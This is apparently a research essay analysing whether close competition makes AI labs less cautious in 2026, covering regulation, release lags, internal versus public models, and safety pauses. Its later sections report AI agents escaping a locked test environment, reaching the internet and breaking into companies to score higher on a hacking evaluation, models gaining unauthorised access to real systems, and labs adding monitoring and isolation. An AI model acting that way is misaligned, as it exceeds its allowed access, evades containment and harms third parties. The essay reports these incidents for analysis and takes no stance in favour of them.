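SB 53 pushes labs towards public disclosure, whereas the EU Code lets them keep much of the detail confidential. Labs covered by SB 53 must publish something by release day, so a safety document published on time is now weaker evidence that a lab is careful by choice. System cards could still get shorter, because the law requires only summaries and a lab could cut everything else.

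The federal government began to oppose state AI laws just before SB 53 took effect. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order that aims to scale back state AI regulation and calls for a federal law to override it, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Labs that expected this effort to succeed had less reason to reorganise their testing around SB 53. If testing didn't change in January 2026, that could mean the law had no effect, labs had adapted in advance, or they didn't expect the law to last.

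### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government has tested some models before release under agreements with individual labs. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the government had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

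These agreements can lengthen a lab's testing period, but the government tests can also replace other tests. A lab that gives a model to government testers might decide it no longer needs a private evaluator for the same risk. The published testing periods for METR or Apollo Research could then shrink even though the model gets more outside testing in total.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a lab can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on their hacking abilities. Under its terms, the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

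The 30 days come before a lab gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom it selects with the government. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes them as 30 days before public release, but the order's text leaves room for a further stage of unspecified length. The time between a model's first government test and its public release could therefore be much longer than 30 days, or much shorter, because 30 days is a maximum. Although the EU's example of 20 business days looks very similar, a lab that allowed only three days would fall far short of it and still be within the American limit.

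Labs knew about the order in advance and tried to change it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had invited leading AI executives before it postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. That draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, calls the final limit of 30 days a "minor win" for the industry.

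A lab that stays out of the framework faces no penalty. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that such a lab may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. They suggest that developers consider building the 30 days into their release schedules. The Center for American Progress (2026) goes further in the title of its piece, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

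Outsiders can't check what the framework requires. The White House finalised it in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even the list of models it covers was unclear. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Without the text, researchers can't tell how much of a release delay in autumn 2026 was due to the lab and how much to the government.

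The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a broader accord with Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole system.

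The accord creates no legal duties and, as Mascellino describes it, sets no testing time. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which isn't the same as testing each new model, so a company could have an auditor without testing any model for longer. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

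### Two releases that the government interrupted

The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a warning from Amazon to the administration, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei to expect a letter imposing export controls. The letter didn't explain the government's concern, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak that could help with hacking, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*.

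People disagreed about whether the evidence justified the decision. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the decision rested on no formal testing process or agreed danger threshold, and that the government's bad relationship with Anthropic makes the government's motive hard to judge. Both accounts of the testing could be true, since officials can run tests without first setting a standard. Cybersecurity experts later wrote that other leading models had the same weakness.

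Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the restriction on June 26, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026) reports. It complied because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks, but said publicly that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

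Part of the long testing period for GPT-5.6 reflects the government's caution rather than OpenAI's. Private red-teaming firms had 36 days to test the model before its general release, but the last 13 came after OpenAI had confirmed the government's restriction. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on June 26, the firms would have had 23 days. OpenAI used the extra time for testing.

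Counts of withheld releases have the same problem, so researchers need to separate holds the government requested from pauses the labs chose. Counting Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as models that labs held back in June 2026 would make the labs look more cautious during a very close race. But Anthropic had already released Fable 5, and OpenAI publicly objected to the kind of process that delayed GPT-5.6.

### Can researchers use these rules as natural experiments?

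In a natural experiment, an outside event changes conditions for some labs and not others. If a new rule covered half the leading labs, researchers could compare how testing changed in the two groups. The comparison would mainly show the rule's effect on testing. It wouldn't directly show the effect of competition, because the rule changes what labs must do, not how closely they compete. Still, researchers need to know the effect of such rules before they can tell how much of the remaining change might come from competition.

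Hardly any leading lab went untouched:

| Company | EU safety and security chapter | US testing agreement | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | 2024, later renegotiated | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | 2024, later renegotiated | Signed |
| Google | Signed | May 2026 | Signed |
| xAI | Signed this chapter only | May 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | May 2026 | Not among the six signatories |
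| Meta | Declined | Not in the May announcement | Signed |

The AI Act also covers Meta, which weakens the most obvious comparison for the EU Code. Chinese labs that don't offer their models in Europe aren't subject to these rules, but they also differ from American labs in chips, customers and domestic law. Comparing regions doesn't help much either. A lab usually tests a model once before releasing it worldwide, so a longer test for European regulators also delays the US release.

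Another problem is that labs choose whether to sign the Code. Suppose a careful lab has always allowed 25 days for testing and signs, while a hasty one has always allowed 5 and doesn't. The signatory tests for 20 days longer than the other lab, although the Code changed nothing. Comparing each lab's testing time before and after the Code removes this error. It doesn't help if labs sign because they already plan to test more, or if they sign to get easier treatment while planning to test less.

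The EU dates are clear, but labs could act before them. Independent experts spent nine months drafting the Code with feedback from developers, so the labs knew roughly what it would require. If a lab raised its testing time from 10 days to 20 in June 2025, comparing July with September would show no effect. Because the duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026, comparing the periods before and after enforcement could in principle show whether fines influence labs more than promises do. But only one dated testing window in the earlier table, Apollo's roughly three days with GPT-6 Astra, comes from after enforcement began.

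The effects of individual events around August 2026 are also hard to separate. The EU's powers began on August 2, one day after the deadline for the secret US framework and only weeks after the Hugging Face incident alarmed the public. If labs tested more that autumn, any or all of the three could be responsible.

SB 53 has a precise start date too, but it covers all the large American labs at once. The September accord has the same drawback, is voluntary, and is so recent that few releases have followed it. Researchers don't know which models count as treated under the June order, because the covered list and the framework are secret.

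The US testing agreements offer a more promising test, since OpenAI and Anthropic had them about two years before Google DeepMind and xAI. Researchers could check whether outside testing changed more at the late signers than at the early ones after May 2026. But the early signers weren't chosen at random, and the government renegotiated their agreements around the same time, so their behavior doesn't show what would have happened without a change. Researchers would also need the government to publish the dates of its tests.

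Many of these rules were responses to the race or to the dangers it produced. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the fight over the June order followed widespread alarm about Mythos. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, EU officials warn that fierce competition is leading labs to release powerful models without enough testing. Suppose closer competition would have cut a lab's testing from 15 days to 8, but a new rule prevents the cut. Testing stays at 15 days, so neither competition nor the rule appears to have had any effect.

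Rivalry can also weaken the rules. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly raised concerns that delayed the May draft. In June he argued that restricting access to the best models would endanger America's position in a global AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If such arguments helped cut the review from 90 days to 30, then rivalry affects caution partly through regulation, and a study that holds regulation constant would miss that part of the effect. But this rivalry is mainly with China, and it doesn't necessarily grow when the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic closes.

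The suspension of Fable 5 comes closest to an outside shock to competition. A government letter suddenly removed one lab's best public model from the market, without any action by its rivals. If a close rival makes labs hurry, OpenAI and Google should have felt less pressure in the following days. But Anthropic still had the model, so the capability gap hadn't changed, and everyone could expect the model to return. The letter also showed other labs that the government might act against them, which could make them more careful for reasons unrelated to competition. And OpenAI received its own request within two weeks, too soon for anyone to have observed its normal response.

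## Internal and public capability: when less caution creates closeness

When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, its public standing against its rivals changed overnight, but no lab's capabilities changed. A lab's decision about when to release a model also changes its public standing without changing its capabilities, and release caution is partly a matter of that timing. Researchers who find a correlation between caution and closeness may therefore be seeing the effect of caution on closeness.

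Less caution can make labs look closer in capability in two ways. A lab that tests less may free up time and computing power for research and really catch up. Or its research may gain nothing, and the lab only looks closer because it releases its models sooner.

### How release lag changes the public gap

Suppose lab A reaches every level of capability $L$ months before lab B. A waits $r_A$ months before it releases a model, and B waits $r_B$ months. If A reaches some level at time $t$, the public gets that level from A at $t + r_A$ and from B at $t + L + r_B$. The difference between these dates is A's public lead:

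$$\text{public lead} = L - (r_A - r_B).$$

If lab A is three months ahead of lab B internally, but waits four months to release its models while B waits one, the two labs will look level publicly.

The next table starts from an internal lead of 6 months, which never changes.

| | Leader's release lag | Follower's release lag | Public lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 months | 3 months | 5 months |
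| Follower cuts its lag by 2 months | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Leader cuts its lag by 2 months | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Both cut by 2 months | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The race looks closer when the follower becomes less cautious about releases, and less close when the leader does. If both become less cautious by the same amount, the public gap doesn't change.

This can make competition appear to affect caution when it doesn't. Suppose the internal lead and the two release lags vary independently and by equal amounts, so neither lab reacts to the other. A regression of B's lag on the public lead then gives a slope of +1/3, so B seems to wait less when the public race is closer, as the claim predicts. The same regression for A gives −1/3, as if close competition made A wait longer. Averaging the two labs' lags cancels the error in this example, but only because both lags vary equally.

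The bias changes again when the public lead is zero. If either lab then cuts its caution, it moves ahead and the gap widens.

This matters because leads are now short. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A lab that changes its release lag by a month or two can therefore create or erase most of a typical lead.

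Labs also release models in steps, so a follower's score rarely matches one of the leader's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that comparing the follower with the next model above or below it makes the time gap too long or too short, and prefers to fit smooth curves. Epoch's estimate for open-weights models also depends on how the models are compared. According to *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, the average lag is four months if an open model counts as caught up once it scores better in at least 5% of statistical samples, and six months if its best estimate has to be higher. Smooth curves help with the steps but not with release lag, because they still use public release dates.

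### How less testing could speed up research

For the case in which a lab really catches up, let $c$ be a lab's caution and $k$ its closeness to its rival:

$$c = \beta k + u, \qquad k = \delta c + v.$$

The claim is that $\beta$, the effect of closeness on caution, is negative. The effect of caution on closeness is $\delta$. Everything else that affects caution is in $u$, and everything else that affects closeness, such as chips and staff, is in $v$. The terms $u$ and $v$ are independent, so there is no confounder.

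Substituting each equation into the other gives

$$c = \frac{u+\beta v}{1-\beta\delta}, \qquad k = \frac{\delta u+v}{1-\beta\delta}.$$

A regression of $c$ on $k$ estimates their covariance divided by the variance of $k$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,k)}{\mathrm{Var}(k)} = \frac{\delta\sigma_u^2+\beta\sigma_v^2}{\delta^2\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2}.$$

Now suppose closeness has no effect on caution ($\beta=0$), each unit of caution that a lab gives up brings it half a unit closer ($\delta=-0.5$), and both variances are 1. The slope is $-0.5/1.25 = -0.4$. A researcher would wrongly conclude that close competition makes labs less cautious. More data wouldn't help, because the estimate would converge to −0.4.

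A real effect can also disappear. If the lab is the leader, cutting its tests puts it further ahead of its rival, so $\delta$ is positive. With $\beta=-0.5$ and $\delta=0.5$, the slope is exactly zero. With $\beta=-0.5$ and $\delta=-0.5$, it is −0.8, which overstates the effect by more than half. To recover $\beta$, a researcher needs an instrument, something that affects caution only by changing closeness.

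The size of the error depends on how much of the variation in closeness comes from caution. In the −0.4 example, caution accounts for a fifth of that variation. If the other causes were three times as variable ($\sigma_v=3$), caution would account for under 3%, and the false slope would shrink to about −0.05. So if labs catch up mostly because of chips, talent or borrowed methods, this reverse causality is a small problem.

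Whether a longer test slows research at all depends on what it holds up. A proposal for mandatory waiting periods by annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, separates three things a wait can block:

- If it blocks only public release, researchers can carry on with the next model, and only the public gap changes.
- If it blocks internal use, researchers have to work without the new model's help.
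- If it blocks further training, the next model is late too.

The proposal would block internal use, at first for 10 days and perhaps eventually for 90. It would let training continue, partly because pausing it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

Giving Apollo Research another week to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have delayed the public release, but not necessarily any research. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's initial internal deployment, however, could have slowed its researchers. A study that measures caution only by how much time outside testers get would miss such internal restrictions, which are more likely to make a lab fall behind its competitors.

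Cutting tests probably frees little computing power. A lab with 500,000 chips could run even OpenAI's huge automated jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 in under an hour and a half. Staff time is harder to replace. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) lists what a public release requires beyond a working model: classifiers that block misuse, interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal work, and extra training for tasks such as slide design that AI researchers don't need. Patel argues that this work slows a lab's research. Only some of the work is caution, though, since a lab would have to build an interface even if its model were perfectly safe.

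### The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models

The best data on unreleased models come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to benchmark scores for internal models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores use the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

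The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) that an internal Anthropic system, which METR calls Model 4, scored 178.6, while Claude Opus 5.5, which was already public, scored 174.5. Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, so the 4.1-point gap is about seven weeks of progress.

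Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's chart to estimate day by day how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one. Between late February and late September 2026, the lead averaged about 5 points, or two months of progress at Anthropic's faster recent pace. The conversion to months is rough because METR's 95% interval for that pace is 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier 15 points a year, so 5 points could be anything from 1.4 to 2.7 months.

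The gap also varied a lot. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the same chart, puts two other internal models only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress. Correcting a public ranking by adding a fixed two months for Anthropic would therefore sometimes be wrong by more than a month.

Faster progress makes the measured gap more sensitive to release dates. If progress is steady at 15 points a year, a model that a lab holds for two months is 2.5 points ahead of the public frontier, compared with nearly 5 points at 29 points a year. The lab's public score then understates its capability by nearly twice as much, even though the lab is no more cautious.

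METR's figures also allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of reverse causality. METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI help adds about 11 of the 29 points a year, or 0.9 a month. A lab that gave up AI help entirely for a month would lose about 0.9 points of real progress, ignoring knock-on effects. In practice, its researchers could fall back on the previous model, so the loss would probably be smaller. A lab that delayed a public release by a month would look about 2.4 points worse on a public index. But the knock-on effects of giving up AI help could grow if AI takes over more of the research, and Anthropic's staff already report much larger speedups from Model 4 than from the models they had in June.

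Public scores can mislead about a lab's pace as well as its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. METR fitted both this explanation and sustained acceleration to models up to Mythos 5, then used each to predict the later models, three of which were internal. The predictions were off by 1.9 points for sustained acceleration and 3.9 for a single jump, according to 新智元. The blogger dprkay found that a jump combined with a smaller acceleration also fits quite well.

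Nobody outside the company can check all of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR quotes Anthropic's reason as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic published less because of its rivals, in a report about how fast it was moving, but this doesn't show that it tested anything less carefully.

The larger problem is that the formula needs both labs' release lags, and these estimates cover only Anthropic's. If OpenAI also holds its models for two months, the public lead equals the internal lead, but if it holds them for one, Anthropic is a month further ahead internally than the public lead indicates.

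Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and let any of them leave the project silently. It probably had to do this to get access, but as a result there is no public ranking of internal models. METR's regular measurements, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, cover only public models.

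The October index, which put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI, left out newer models at both labs. Anthropic had Model 4, and OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withheld on September 28 after poor results on alignment evaluations, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The index is therefore very weak evidence of which lab was ahead.

### How withholding Mythos Preview changed the ranking

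Most of Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from late February 2026. In April, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The public got nothing comparable until Claude Fable 5 on June 9, about three and a half months after staff got access. That delay was slightly longer than o1's lead on Epoch's index.

The software scores reported earlier show how this affected the public ranking. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview scored 77.8, while Anthropic's best public model just before Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.2. A rival whose public model scored 70 would have ranked first in public, 0.8 points ahead of Anthropic, while being 7.8 points behind Mythos Preview. Without any change to its own model, the rival would have fallen 10 points behind when Fable 5 came out with a score of 80, then returned to first when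 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days later. Brinton's average gap also depends on which models are available. Counting the period when Fable 5 was unavailable raises it from about 5 points to 5.4.

The race between labs looked close partly because Anthropic had withheld its best model, Mythos Preview. A researcher would probably record this as a cautious decision during a close race, which counts against the claim that close competition makes labs less cautious. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, the researcher would have recorded less caution and a wider gap, which would also count against the claim. Since the public data would count against the claim either way, we can't learn much from this case about how competition affects caution.

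There was a plausible safety reason to hold the model back. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A comparison of publicly released models would therefore have missed considerably more in hacking skills than in general ability.

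Anthropic's researchers could still use the model while it was withheld from the public, so withholding it didn't necessarily slow their work. It may even have helped, if Patel is right that preparing a public release takes effort away from research. In that case, a single decision to withhold a model can make a lab look very cautious, lower its public ranking and extend its internal lead.

Patel expects this gap to widen because the leading lab would earn more by reaching much more capable AI first than by selling access to its current model, and because new releases may provoke governments or the public. Safety concerns could also widen it. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quotes an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe the labs can safely release their internal models. If the leaders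 hold models back longer for any reason, followers will seem to catch up in public. Release lags would then lengthen as the race appeared closer, even if competition were making every lab less careful with the models it does release.

### Did xAI and DeepSeek catch up by cutting tests?

If less caution helps labs catch up, the effect should be easiest to see at labs that rose quickly and published little about safety. xAI, founded in 2023, was close behind Anthropic on LM Arena by March 2026. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card the following month. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 with a detailed paper on its training but no results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

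Both labs may have run tests they didn't publish. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. We don't know how many days either lab spent on such tests.

Still, we can estimate how much time they could have saved by skipping tests. Most of the known testing windows at their rivals lasted three days to four weeks, so a lab that skipped such a test would release each model up to a month sooner. Even six months, the longest figure for GPT-4, would be a small part of what xAI had to make up, because xAI started from nothing at about the time GPT-4 came out.

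Moving computing power from safety to research wouldn't have added much either. Gan's race model sets safety's share of computing power at 5%. If a lab that spends 50% on research moved all of safety's 5% there, research would have 10% more computing power.

xAI's growth in computing power was far larger. It opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips and doubled that number within months. It also hired experienced researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading labs. Chips and talent together seem a much better explanation for most of its rise than skipped tests, although we can't say how much each contributed.

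Chips explain DeepSeek's rise less well. DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 Nvidia chips to train V3, the model on which it built R1, though that figure leaves out earlier experiments. It relied heavily on efficient design and published research. OpenAI accused it of training on the output of OpenAI's models, which would also have helped it catch up without doing all the original work. Every other lab could read the same papers, so published methods can't be the whole explanation, and DeepSeek's engineers must have used them unusually well.

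Two labs chosen because they rose quickly are also a poor test of whether less caution helps labs catch up. Many developers publish no safety results and remain far behind, while Anthropic published a 317-page system card in June 2026 and led the October index. A fair comparison would include labs that failed to catch up and check whether each lab's testing changed before its position did.

Skipped tests could matter more in the most recent period. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weights models, the kind DeepSeek releases, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. Tech Jacks Solutions, in its summary of Epoch's analysis, notes that the true lag may be longer because closed labs keep some advanced models unreleased. If closed labs hold their models for two months, roughly as long as Anthropic did, and open-weights labs hold theirs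 for two weeks, the formula gives an internal lead of five and a half months for a public lead of four.

A month saved on testing would be a quarter of that four-month public gap. Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer together, so even 13 days could decide which ranks first, since Anthropic's models improve by about a point on the AECI in that time.

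## Safety slowdowns during the close race of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed the training of their best models and gave safety as the reason, at a time when a two-week delay could decide which of them ranked first. If close competition simply made labs less cautious, we wouldn't expect these slowdowns.

### What the labs stopped and for how long

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies to score higher on a hacking evaluation. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes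 these incidents partly to "a failure of operational security" and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Both labs then paused some of their reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards a model for good results. The August entries below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

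| Lab | What stopped | How long | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Secure the research environments and monitor more of the training |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | Gather more evidence that its models are aligned |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on September 1 | Add real-time monitoring and isolate the models better |
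| OpenAI, from late September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Tighten security after a model reached the internet |
| Anthropic, from November | Start of pretraining for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Protect the model's weights and improve alignment |

The September halt began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters also reported OpenAI's October 23 announcement that it had resumed training its most advanced models, with internet access barred. The announcement came well over 11 days after the halt began. OpenAI may have resumed training its most advanced models later than other work, or it may have waited to announce the restart.

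Each of these slowdowns was partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products during the August pause, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's current models stayed available during the November delay, while the company moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to projects such as alignment.

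Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Like the proposed 10-day block on internal use, this wait could slow the research itself.

### How close the race was

On October 27, between the September halt and the November delay, Anthropic led OpenAI by one point on the Artificial Analysis index. I have no August reading from that index, but the leading labs were already very close on LM Arena in March, so the race was probably close in August too.

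Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on its version of Epoch's index, so a six-week delay would set it back about 3.3 points if it could make up none of the lost time. That is most of the 4.1-point gap between the internal Model 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through post-training while it waits.

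### Delays that weren't about safety

Google, Meta and xAI also had delays in 2026, but the reported causes were weak performance, software problems and power failures. A delay alone is therefore not evidence of caution, because six weeks without power leave the same gap in the release record as six weeks spent improving alignment methods.

Competition can lengthen a delay caused by weak performance. If a lab's new model would rank tenth, releasing it would gain the lab little, and another month of training may be worth more. A researcher who counted that month as a safety delay would conclude that close competition makes labs more careful.

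A lab's actions during a delay are more informative than the delay's length. In August, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return. OpenAI made security changes to the environments where its models ran. These steps take substantial effort, and a lab whose model was merely disappointing would have little reason to take them. A lab that takes them could still have mixed motives, since it might find safety work easier to do while a model is late anyway.

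### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic slow down?

The July breach is the best explanation for OpenAI's first pause. OpenAI says it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running where they could execute code or use tools with internet access "immediately following" the incident. The fixes also match the failure, since OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which had covered only the runs it considered most dangerous. The September halt followed a similar failure.

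But Altman told TIME that the August decision wasn't about a single incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He said OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" and were advancing faster than the company expected. His explanation fits the hold on the largest training run, since better network security alone would not have given OpenAI the evidence of alignment it wanted.

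OpenAI's other stated reason was that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It reached this view on August 7, so the finding can't have caused the restrictions it imposed right after the breach, but it did lead to stricter monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) classes the finding as a hazard, meaning a possible harm, because nobody had reported an actual attack. OpenAI was therefore responding both to damage that had already happened and to a danger it had measured.

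Political pressure probably mattered less, at least in August. Calls for the government to intervene had been building for months, according to Axios, but the Trump administration was pushing the other way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The labs signed their accord with Trump six weeks after OpenAI's August statement.

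Staff pressure is harder to dismiss as a cause of the summer pauses. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter urging the US government to back an international way of slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. It may have made the pauses easier to continue or announce, but OpenAI had a pressing reason to stop the riskiest work even without it.

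A shortage of computing power could also lead a lab to suspend training to free up chips for customers. OpenAI did run short in September and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But that shortage came from heavy use of Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, after the August pause. The shortage might have reduced what OpenAI gave up by halting training in late September, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also stopped testing, or why it barred internet access before resuming. The new monitoring also worsened any shortage by adding roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

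Reputation is a plausible additional motive at both labs. Altman said that shifting towards safety would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Anthropic, however, disclosed its August pauses only on August 31, nearly two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. A lab that paused mainly to look responsible would probably have disclosed the pauses sooner.

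The November delay was public from the start, and Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as showing that it believes in the laws he proposes, so influencing legislators was an openly stated aim. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's record stock market debut raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The money may have made a delay easier to afford, though new shareholders could also have pressed for speed.

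Amodei argues that reputation can turn competition into a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff makes labs more cautious even while competition for customers makes them less so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may name a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about the practice's importance. He also objects that Anthropic draws others into a faster race by trying to lead.

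### How rising danger can hide the effect of competition

Suppose a lab would stop training for 30 days after a breach if it had no close rivals, but stops for only 14 because a rival is one point behind. Competition has cut the pause by more than half, but an observer would see only that a lab in a close race paused for longer than it ever had before.

The same thing can happen in a regression. Let $c$ be caution in days, $k$ closeness, $d$ the danger of the lab's models, and $u$ everything else, unrelated to the other two:

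$$c = \beta k + \gamma d + u.$$

If a researcher leaves out danger, the estimated effect of closeness is

$$\beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(k,d)}{\mathrm{Var}(k)}.$$

Suppose each point of closeness removes one day of caution ($\beta=-1$) and each point of danger adds two ($\gamma=2$). If danger rises by an average of half a point for each point of closeness, the estimated effect of competition is $-1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 0$, even though closeness reduces caution.

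Danger can hide the effect or exaggerate it, depending on which lab is improving. When a follower builds a much better model, as in this example, closeness and danger both rise, which hides the effect. When the leader builds one, danger rises but the race becomes less close, which exaggerates the effect. If danger falls by half a point for each point of closeness, the estimate is −2, twice the true effect. A study that combines leaders and followers could produce almost any estimate.

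Adding a measure of danger to the regression doesn't fully solve this, because danger is partly a mediator if a close rival leads a lab to train more capable models sooner.

Pauses that follow incidents are also hard to interpret, because a lack of caution can cause the incidents. Suppose two labs have equally dangerous models, but only one has properly isolated its test environment. The other has a breach and pauses for two weeks. Counting days of pause would make the lab with the breach look more careful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses partly made up for weak safeguards, so they are better evidence that the labs respond to failures than that they were cautious beforehand.

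### Slower training without slower releases

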